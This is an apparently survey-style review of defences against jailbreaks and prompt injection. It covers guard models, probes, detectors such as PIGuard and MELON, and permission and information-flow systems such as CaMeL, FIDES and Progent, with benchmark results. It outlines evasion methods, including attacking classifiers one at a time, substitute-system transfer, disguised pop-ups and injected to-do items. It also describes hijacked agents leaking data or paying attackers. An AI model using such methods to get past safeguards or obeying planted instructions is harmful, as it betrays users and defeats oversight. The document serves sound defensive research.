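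Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because an attacker can't easily control a model's internal activations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that this is not always true. They gave an attacker full access to two small models and to a detector that looks for the activations typical of a refusal. The attacks produced harmful answers and escaped detection 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

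An attacker with that much access could also switch the detector off, so this is little evidence about how a closed product would fare. But it shows that harmful requests need not leave a fixed trace in the activations. Zhang and colleagues found that such detectors also wrongly flag harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake.

### Open guard models

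Smaller developers can download a guard model, a safety classifier that someone else has trained and released, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters, including some open guard models, on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on closely related topics. The table gives the results for requests without jailbreaks. The researchers measured the filters' delay separately, on conversations from a multi-turn attack.

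| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Delay in seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

The false-positive rates are much higher than Anthropic's partly because the harmless requests were chosen to be difficult to classify. One was for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved, the counterpart of a request for bomb-making instructions.

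The study then tested ten kinds of jailbreak on seven language models. Some attacks that work well on an unprotected model are easy to detect. One succeeded 99% of the time against Mistral 7B, but Llama Guard flagged nearly every attempt. Another, which disguises requests as programming tasks, got past Llama Guard 45% of the time on Vicuna, though most of those attempts produced no harmful answer.

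Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, and that earlier research may have overestimated the danger. One of the six filters flagged everything, which makes the first conclusion less impressive. The reasoning model o3 is better evidence for it because it let through fewer than 5% of attempts in most cases, but it is slow and flagged 14% of the harmless requests. The attacks were also not designed to evade filters.

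Newer guard models still miss many jailbreaks. In *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard 4 detected 69% to 73% of jailbreaks, depending on which of three older language models the jailbreaks targeted. OpenAI's moderation service detected 33% to 40%, and Prompt Guard detected 53% to 59%. Prompt Guard detected nearly everything in Xin and colleagues' tests, so the two studies probably used different versions or settings.

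### Attacking the whole system

In a product, an attacker has to beat the input classifier, the main model and the output classifier with one prompt. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open system with these layers to see how much protection they give together. They put various guard models around Qwen3-14B and let each system refuse 15% of harmless requests. That rate favours the defence but would be far too high for a real product.

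Ordinary attacks often got past the open guard models. The best classifier was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model given a few examples in its prompt. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google made by training Gemma 2 further. When Gemma 2 screened both requests and answers, a strong existing attack failed on every one of a set of clearly harmful requests.

The researchers then developed an attack that targets each component in turn and combines the results. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests, with up to 40 rewordings of each. A version developed entirely on a substitute system with different classifiers succeeded on 33%. The layers still gave some protection, because the combined attack made the main model less likely to give a useful harmful answer.

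The stronger version of the attack depends on knowing which component blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to make all refusals look alike, and to run every check even after one has blocked an attempt, so that attackers can't tell from the response time which one it was. They also recommend keeping the guard models private and unlike any public ones, which makes it harder to practise on a substitute. Their method of attacking one component at a time also exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

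Automated search has also defeated classifiers in commercial use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such search got at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers on three Claude models and reduced the models' abilities by less than 5%.

### What suspending accounts adds

Finding a jailbreak usually takes many attempts, and a classifier that judges each conversation separately doesn't limit their number. A company can limit them by suspending accounts that trigger the classifier too often. If the classifier blocks a share $d$ of an attacker's attempts and the company suspends an account after $m$ blocks, each account allows about $m/d$ attempts. For example, if the classifier blocks half of all attempts and the limit is ten blocks, each account allows about 20 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who needed 198,000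 attempts, the number it took to find one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's last contest, would need almost 10,000 accounts.

Any limit on the number of blocks before suspending an account must allow for false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations has a 39% chance of at least one block, so suspending accounts after a single block would be unfair. Ten blocks would be extremely unlikely if false positives were spread evenly across users, but a virologist, who asks about viruses every day, will get more than most. A company would therefore need to review an account's activity before suspending it.

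Suspensions help much less against an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute system. That version of STACK needs at most 40 attempts per request on the real system, so McKenzie and colleagues expect monitoring to be less likely to catch it.

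## Detecting prompt injection while an agent is working

Training doesn't stop every injection, so developers also use detectors that check what an agent reads or does as it works. Their task is harder than that of jailbreak classifiers because a planted instruction can be harmless in itself, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is harmless if the user types it but an attack if it comes from a document.

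Whether an instruction is an attack depends on what the user asked for. Suppose a landlord's email asks the tenant to pay a deposit into a certain account. An agent told to pay the deposit needs that email, but an agent told only to summarise the day's mail should not pay anything. A detector that reads only the email will classify it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

### Marking untrusted text

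Spotlighting, developed at Microsoft, alters all outside text so that the model can tell where it came from, and instructs the model never to obey text marked this way. It doesn't try to recognise attacks. Hines and colleagues describe three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so "two rooms, quiet street" in a flat listing becomes "two^rooms,^quiet^street". Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

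They tested these on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to abandon the task and reply with one particular word. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not affect performance on ordinary language tasks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on encoded text, so the researchers recommend encoding only for more capable models.

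The marks may work mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which makes the model less likely to react to it, rather than by showing the model where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found this for a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. The paper also predicts that the method will work less well in some languages.

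Spotlighting has done much worse in tests with agents. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, it made almost no difference against either the standard attack or the adaptive search. The one-word attack in the original experiment was probably much easier to resist than a planted task that resembles the agent's normal work.

### Scanning text before the agent reads it

A classifier can instead check each tool result before the agent sees it. In the apartment hunt, it would read the listing and estimate the probability that it contains an injection. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, the software removes the listing or the suspicious part, and the agent continues without it. Microsoft sells one such detector, Prompt Shields, and researchers have released another, PIGuard.

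Such classifiers can learn to flag text because of a single word. *InjecGuard* (2024), which describes an earlier version of PIGuard, found that two existing detectors flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore". A listing that advises tenants to ignore the building work next door might be flagged for the same reason. PIGuard's developers trained it to avoid this mistake.

Rules that search for suspicious phrases miss many carefully worded attacks. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested his own rule-based detector on three collections of attacks. It caught about 92% of those that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones.

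*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard against an inexpensive adaptive attack. A language model writes an injection and revises it up to six times, using the success rate of each attempt but without being told which defence is in place. On GPT-4o-mini, the standard AgentDojo attack never got past PIGuard, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% with no defence. The adaptive attack's success rate against PIGuard was only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the longer search by Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

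The attacks worked best when the user told the agent to take its tasks from outside text. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini when the user had fully specified the task, but 54.2% when the request was something like "do everything on my to-do list". In the second case, the attacker can add an item that looks like all the others on the list, so a filter trained to find instructions in data has nothing unusual to detect.

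Filters can also stop the agent from doing its job. Ma et al. found that PIGuard reduced the completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model they tested. One likely reason is that an agent reads many passages during a task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, an agent that reads 50 of them has a chance of about $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39%, of losing at least one. However, He et al. found much smaller effects on two small models. With PIGuard, task completion rose from 61.9% to 63.9% on Qwen3-4B and fell from 48.5% to 45.4% on a Llama model, so the effect may depend on the model and on how the filter is set up.

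### Running the agent twice

A detector can also look at what the agent is about to do. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that an agent hijacked by an injection is no longer acting on the user's request, so it should do much the same thing if that request is removed.

At each step, MELON's second run, called the masked run, gets everything the tools have returned so far, with a neutral task that needs no tools in place of the user's request. Let $C$ be the tool calls that the real agent is about to make and $H$ all the calls made so far in the masked run. MELON stops the agent if

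$$\max_{c \in C,\; h \in H} \cos\big(\phi(c), \phi(h)\big) > \theta,$$

where $\phi$ turns a call into a list of numbers that is similar for similar calls, and $\theta$ is a threshold. $H$ includes earlier calls because the real agent may finish some of the user's task before it turns to the planted one, while the masked run has nothing else to do and goes straight to it.

The table shows how this would work in four situations.

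| Situation | Agent with the user's request | Masked run | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean listing | Messages the landlord | No tool call | No |
| Listing orders the agent to email a bank statement to a stranger, and the agent obeys | Emails the stranger | Emails the stranger | Yes |
| Same listing, but the agent ignores the order | Messages the landlord | Emails the stranger | No |
| User asks the agent to pay the rent, and an attacker has changed the account number in the landlord's notice | Pays the attacker | No tool call | No |

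The third row shows why MELON compares the two runs instead of raising an alarm whenever the masked run calls a tool. In that case, the agent has resisted the attack by itself, so stopping it would only prevent the user from getting the task done.

The fourth row shows a gap in the method. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested MELON on tasks where the agent has to rely on what it reads. MELON stopped nearly all attacks meant to make the agent call a different tool, but gave little protection when the attacker changed a detail such as an account number or falsified a fact the agent's decision depended on. An agent with MELON also took 1.9 times as long as an undefended one and used 2.1 times as many input tokens.

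On static tests, MELON combined with a defensive prompt cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 0.32%, and the agent still completed 68.72% of users' tasks under attack. An attacker who knows the method can try to make MELON's two runs differ, for example with text that affects the agent only when it also has the user's request. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON 89% of the time.

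He et al. compared spotlighting, PIGuard and MELON on Qwen3-4B. The static column averages results from five attacks on all 420 cases, while the adaptive columns cover six attacks on the 40 vulnerable cases, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Static attacks, average | Adaptive attacks, average | Most successful adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
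| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 52.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 30.0% |

PIGuard stopped most of the static attacks but gave no protection on average against the adaptive ones. MELON stopped about a third of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It did not help on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, where the average attack success rate was 14.6% with MELON and 14.2% without a defence.

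### Reading the activations for a change of task

*Get my drift?* looks for the same change of purpose inside the model. The method in *Get my drift?* (2024) records the model's activations at the last token of its input twice, first when it has read only the user's task $x_{\text{user}}$, and again when it has also read the outside text $d$. For each layer $\ell$, the detector computes

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(x_{\text{user}}, d) - h_\ell(x_{\text{user}}),$$

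where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at that layer. A classifier trained on clean and poisoned examples then decides from these differences whether the model has taken on a new task.

In the apartment hunt, the first reading of the activations would reflect a search for a flat. An ordinary listing should change the activations as text about flats usually does, while a listing that orders the agent to send an email should change them as a new task does. The researchers report that the classifiers perform well on their test data. Like other probes, the method needs access to the model's internals.

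The little evidence on adaptive attacks is unfavourable. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have evaded detectors of this type with universal strings, which work when added to many different injections. The method may also work poorly when a user tells the agent to follow a to-do list, because the agent is then supposed to take on new tasks from outside text.

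### Checking the output with ordinary code

All these detectors rely on a model's judgement or behaviour. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared several such defences with a simple check in ordinary program code. A chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had three secrets in its system prompt, including an access token, and an attacking model used direct injection, posing as a user to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the ones that revealed most, and rewrote them for the next round.

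The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. One configuration had no defence, and six used a single defence each. The other two combined all the defences, one with the output check and one without. The table shows when the attacker first scored at least 0.9 out of 1 against each single defence. A reply that contained all three secrets scored 0.9.

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
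|---|---:|
| Filter on the user's messages, using fixed patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's messages | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy written into the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output check in program code | Held for all 500 |

The output check compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks it if any string of text appears in both. Even if an attacker persuaded the model to write a script that includes the real access token, the check would find the token and block the reply. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included this check, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000.

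This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers measured leaks with the same kind of text comparison. They acknowledge that a reply that paraphrased, encoded or spelled out a secret could have passed the check and also been counted as no leak. The check can detect only secrets that the developer has listed in advance, in the form listed. It would not detect an agent sending money to the wrong account or recommending a damp flat.

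The other defences also worked better together than alone. With all of them in place except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks revealed something, but the highest score was 0.10. Since each secret was worth 0.30, none of the three leaked in recognisable form. Deep and most of his colleagues work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. Their simplest advice is to keep secrets out of prompts.

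### Instructions shown on a web page

Many web agents look at screenshots, so an attacker can also target them through the visible page. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark of such attacks that uses pop-ups resembling ordinary notices. A pop-up may show a notice that the user's session has expired, with a button to sign in again. The button leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file, but the screenshot does not show where it leads.

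The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes, which makes 180 pages for each of two types of agent. One type receives only screenshots, while the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. Both use Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model.

The researchers tested eleven defences, ten of which also work for the screenshot agent:

- Six detectors look for injected content. WARD, in two sizes, is a trained model that reads the page and the user's task. SnapGuard measures visual features of the screenshot and looks for phrases that call for action. The other three are two simple classifiers and a general vision model with a detection prompt.
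- DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task.
- Three defences add a warning to the agent's prompt, and a fourth, ICD, adds worked examples of caution.

For each page and defence, a language model received a description of the defence and rewrote the pop-up's title, text and button label. It could also change the background. It had at most ten attempts and received the agent's and the defence's responses after each one. The researchers then ran the best version three more times. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, granted the permission or typed anything into the fake sign-in form before the defence intervened.

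| Defence | Agent with page elements: original page | Refined page | Screenshot agent: original page | Refined page |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

Refined pages succeeded about 92% of the time against both agents, averaged over all the defences. But refinement made little difference for most defences, because hiding the harmful purpose already let the original pages succeed at least 87% of the time. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction had stopped every attack on the agent with page elements in an older set of pop-ups that openly stated what the attacker wanted.

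SnapGuard's good initial result was partly accidental. Plain borders in the screenshots triggered its check on image complexity, which produced nearly all its alarms. The refined pages did not trigger the check in this way.

The attacks also worked on other agents. Zhang and colleagues took the refined pages that had succeeded against the Qwen agent in at least two of three runs and tested them unchanged on agents built on two other models with the same defences. With page elements, the average attack success rate was 84.1% against Gemma 4 and 94.7% against Muse Glimmer. With screenshots only, it was 92.2% and 83.9%, respectively. These rates apply only to pages that had already worked against the Qwen agent, but they suggest that an attacker could develop attacks on a freely available model without querying the real target. All three models are small, so the experiment doesn't show how the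 largest commercial agents would do.

Stricter detectors would interrupt many legitimate tasks. DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the agent that had page elements. The researchers also retrained the larger WARD model on their attack pages, which cut the original attacks' success rate to zero for both agents. But WARD's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the agent with page elements and to 38.9% for the screenshot agent. A real session-expiry notice can look exactly like a fake one, and WARD had apparently learned to flag both.

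## Limiting what a deceived agent is able to do

Training and detection are meant to keep planted instructions from influencing an agent. Other defences are designed on the assumption that some will get through, and use ordinary software to control which of the agent's actions take effect.

These defences use three older ideas from computer security. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent looking for a flat needs permission to message landlords but not to open bank statements. A reference monitor is software that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. It works only if no action can bypass it, attackers cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. Information-flow control means labelling data by its source and blocking actions that would send the data anywhere its label does not allow. With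 labels, a monitor can let the agent email a landlord the user's phone number but not the user's bank statement.

### One task through CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines all three ideas. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, the system uses two language models. The privileged model plans the task and never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

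Suppose a user asks the agent to send Priya, a colleague, the document she requested in the last meeting, and says that the details are in the meeting notes. From this request alone, the privileged model writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = quarantined_model("What is Priya's email address?", notes)
title    = quarantined_model("Which document did Priya ask for?", notes)
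document = read_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An attacker has edited the notes to replace Priya's address with their own and add an instruction to delete the user's calendar. The instruction has no effect, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the notes were opened, and the program has no step that deletes a calendar. The quarantined model can at most return a false address or title.

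It does return the false address. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, records where each value came from and who may read it. By the last line, the record shows that the address came from the notes and that only the user and Priya may read the document. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the email tool's policy, a Python function that inspects the call and returns a decision with a reason. Suppose this policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attached document, a rule that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls "permitted flow". The attacker is not a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the email, even though neither model detected the attack.

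The same policy would allow an attack that changed the document's title instead of the address. Priya would then receive the wrong document, provided she was allowed to read it. The policy can also block legitimate work. If Priya had asked for a document she did not yet have permission to read, the interpreter would stop the email until the user approved it.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

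Most of the evidence on these designs comes from AgentDojo, which simulates four settings: an office workspace, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes the original version, which has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Its developers call their attacks relatively simple. According to Hofer and colleagues, the planted text sits inside realistic content, such as an email body, and a program afterwards checks for effects such as a transfer of money.

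*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's published results with OpenAI's o3. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack succeeded of the kind it is meant to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. For comparison, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) found that 25.2% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4o, an older model.

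The loss of seven percentage points is an average, and the loss is far larger for some kinds of work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a rerun of CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5% of them with its policies switched on, about half as many as with the policies off.

The researchers who did the rerun also found mistakes in how CaMeL's interpreter passes labels between values. When a program fails, CaMeL also writes a new one outside the interpreter and treats it as free of untrusted influence, even though the new program depends on error messages from the failed one. These flaws are in the software rather than the idea, but CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the software actually does.

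### Four other designs

FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps two labels on every piece of data. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain, one label can record the set $W$ of people who might have written the data, and the other the set $R$ of people who may read it. When the agent combines $x$ and $y$, the labels of the result are

$$W(x,y) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(x,y) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

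When two pieces of data are combined, anyone who could have written either one might have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it. FIDES requires that consequential actions, such as payments, not depend on untrusted data, and that information go only to people allowed to read it.

These rules stop an ordinary agent from doing a lot of useful work. Once the agent has read an email from a stranger, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so it can no longer make a payment. On average across AgentDojo's four settings, a GPT-4o agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them.

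FIDES reduces this loss by storing untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner needs information from that text, an isolated model can supply it in a restricted format. For example, a yes-or-no answer to whether an email requests a meeting gives an attacker only one bit of influence over the plan. FIDES completed 50% of the tasks with the rules on, although this test did not include restricted answers. AgentDojo counted three attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none had broken the policy. AgentDojo counts some attempts as successes even when the policy blocks them.

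*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, instead works out which earlier passages matter for the next step, using either a second language model or a small network that measures how strongly each passage affects the output. It combines the labels of the relevant passages and hides any passage whose label is more restrictive than the combined label. If it wrongly leaves out an untrusted passage, the agent cannot see that passage, so the mistake makes the agent less useful but not less secure. When a tool call would break the policy, RTBAS asks the user.

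In the AgentDojo tests, RTBAS refused these calls instead of asking the user. It stopped every attack that violated the policy, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the screener. It did worst on Slack, where it completed 22% to 33% of tasks, because many of them involve acting on content from an untrusted website.

Progent does not label data. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model read the user's request and write rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a program called a solver checks whether the new policy $P'$ satisfies

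$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Progent automatically applies changes to an agent's policy that only remove permissions. Any other change needs approval. For example, an email from Alice may contain a to-do list that requires the agent to post on Slack, which its first policy did not allow. A later email may tell the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. Both lead to requests for new permissions, and the approver has to distinguish the legitimate request from the attack.

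Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. However, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every request, so the limit on new permissions had no effect in this test. The 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o writes rules when attacks do not target the rule-writing. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which is encouraging because a careful user could realistically review that many.

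Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE records which events could have influenced each action. Its policies are rules in Datalog, a language for logical queries, so a rule can trace influence from a web page through several agents to an email. FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action never runs, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and its record of events is accurate.

| System | What it labels or records | Who writes the policy | What it guarantees |
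|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Possible writers and permitted readers of each piece of data | The developer | No direct copying of confidential data to people who may not read it, and no consequential action based on untrusted data |
| RTBAS | Trust and secrecy of each passage in the conversation | The developer and the user | No action that breaks the policy without the user's confirmation |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments only | A language model, with optional fixed rules from people | No new permissions without approval |
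| FORGE | Events that could have influenced each action | A person, or a model whose translation a person checks | No forbidden action, if FORGE sees every action and records events correctly |

Palumbo and colleagues compared several policies on the same GPT-4o agent, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks in each of five rounds. In every row except the first, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The tool filter has a language model decide which tools to permit based on the user's request. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for an action and where its arguments came from.

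| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES policy, enforced by FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Provenance policy, enforced by FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The FIDES row shows results for its policy on AgentDojo's standard agent, presumably without the hidden variables that let FIDES complete more tasks. On these figures alone, many developers would choose the tool filter, which is simple and only slightly reduces the number of tasks completed. The argument for FORGE's policies is that they also limit which permitted tools an attacker can misuse, and how. A fixed set of simple attacks hardly tests this.

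### The three-part rule, sandboxes and confirmation prompts

Developers can also reduce the risk without tracking data. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends considering, for high-risk uses, the rule of thumb that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate with the outside. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", because an agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft, but an agent without access to private data could still delete files or place an order.

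The flat-hunting agent needs all three abilities, as do many useful agents. FORGE can apply the rule to each action instead of to the whole agent. Its policy blocks an action $a$ when

$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a),$$

that is, when the agent is sending something outside and both untrusted text and sensitive data could have influenced it. In a small test, an agent whose only defence was a prompt forbidding leaks sent top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials. With this rule, none of five attacks succeeded.

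Software can also take tools away from an agent partway through a task. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, shows that this can fail if a tool is removed too late. If an agent reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then loses its email tool, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret before the tool is removed. The software therefore has to remove the tool before the agent reads anything untrusted, which rules out tasks that end with a reply.

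Sandboxes restrict which files an agent can open and which network addresses it can reach. They complement a monitor such as FORGE, which cannot detect network traffic that bypasses the software libraries it monitors. A sandbox can block that traffic, but it cannot check whether an email to a permitted address contains the right attachment.

Confirmation prompts let the user decide when the software cannot. Too many prompts teach people to click through them, which the Frontier Model Forum warns may create an "illusion of oversight". Zhong and colleagues tested how many prompts were needed in 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks involving private data. Asking every time was unnecessary in 11 of them. RTBAS, with a language model as its screener, asked unnecessarily in three, but in four others it hid the data and continued when it should have asked.

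How much an approval covers also matters. Dongol describes a user who approves an email reply, and a planted instruction that uses the approval to send private data before the reply goes out. The attack works if the approval covers the next use of the email tool, whatever the message, but the monitor blocks it if the approval covers only the exact message and recipient. Even then, a user who approves every request without reading it gets no protection.

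### What a permitted action can still do

None of these designs checks whether the content of a permitted action is true. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, one email can tell the isolated model to return an empty summary. FIDES would deliver it, because the user asked for a summary and no forbidden action took place. CaMeL explicitly excludes such harms from its scope, and Progent excludes attacks that persuade an agent to favour one valid option over another.

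The designs also struggle when the next step depends on untrusted text. By Costa and colleagues' count, this applies to 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, or about 20 of the 97 tasks overall. The high share in banking helps explain the poor results there. A policy can require a rent payment to go to a known account, but the amount still has to come from the landlord's notice. A request to do everything on a to-do list is harder still, because no model can write the program before reading the list.

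Confidential information can also leak through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose a program opens one web page if a document mentions a merger and a different page if it does not. No part of the document leaves the computer, but whoever runs the two pages learns whether there is a merger. FIDES guarantees only "explicit secrecy". For any fixed sequence of actions $g$, and any two sets of stored data $d_1$ and $d_2$ with the same public part,

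$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where $=_L$ means that the public parts are identical. The condition holds for each sequence separately, so it does not cover what an observer learns from which sequence the agent chose. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid almost every outside action after the agent had read something confidential. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker had triggered.

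All the guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. In one AgentDojo test, RTBAS did not track a possible injection in text the user had written, because it treated the user's own text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing Progent's policy rules by hand as error-prone. A model that translates written rules into Datalog for FORGE may also leave out a condition.

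### Whether a guarantee answers the objection to static tests

In the abstract of a June 2026 paper, Narisetty and colleagues warned that developers had validated CaMeL, FIDES, Progent, RTBAS and FORGE only on static tests, which had earlier made much weaker defences look strong. The warning is overstated. They acknowledge later in the paper that Progent's developers had also attacked the model that updates Progent's rules, with success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, and that other researchers had retested Progent and CaMeL on a harder benchmark.

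For some attacks, a guarantee does answer the objection. Let $A(P)$ again be the set of calls that a fixed policy allows, and let $H$ be the set of calls that would serve the attacker. If the monitor checks every call correctly, then for any text the attacker plants,

$$\text{harmful calls that run} \;\subseteq\; A(P) \cap H.$$

If the policy allows no harmful call, an attacker gains nothing by trying thousands of wordings. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their adaptive tests for much the same reason. The protection does not depend on the attacks being weak, though a static test can still reveal bugs in the software.

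If the set contains any calls, the guarantee does not cover them. The attacker then only needs to deceive a model, which adaptive attacks are good at. In the meeting example, a better-worded injection cannot get an email sent to the attacker's address, but it might make the quarantined model pick the wrong document for Priya. An attacker can also target anything that changes $P$, such as the model that updates Progent's rules or the person who approves the changes. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports three adaptive attacks that significantly raised success rates against particular agent defences, so surrounding a model with other software is not enough by itself.

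Narisetty and colleagues tested this weak point in Progent. They ran AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace tasks three times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and as the writer of the rules. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. They also tried an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised step so that the model would add it to the rules, and this succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent reduced task completion under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

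This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. The researchers, whose company builds security tools of this kind, used one handwritten attack and only eight user tasks per setting. They suspect that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. No attack on the workspace tasks succeeded even without a defence, so the comparison depends entirely on the banking and Slack tasks. They propose next testing an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows.

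## What can be proved about a defence, and arguments that none can be complete

Permission systems guarantee limits on what an agent can do, whatever text it reads. Researchers now check some of these guarantees by computer. *The LLMbda Calculus* includes a machine-checked theorem of this kind, and Dongol proved or refuted the security of 25 example agents. Proofs about filters are harder to get. A certificate proves that no change of a stated kind to a prompt can defeat a particular filter. It covers every attack of that kind, including those nobody has tried, so its value depends on how many real attacks are of that kind. Other researchers have tried to prove that no perfect filter can exist, and their proofs also depend on assumptions.

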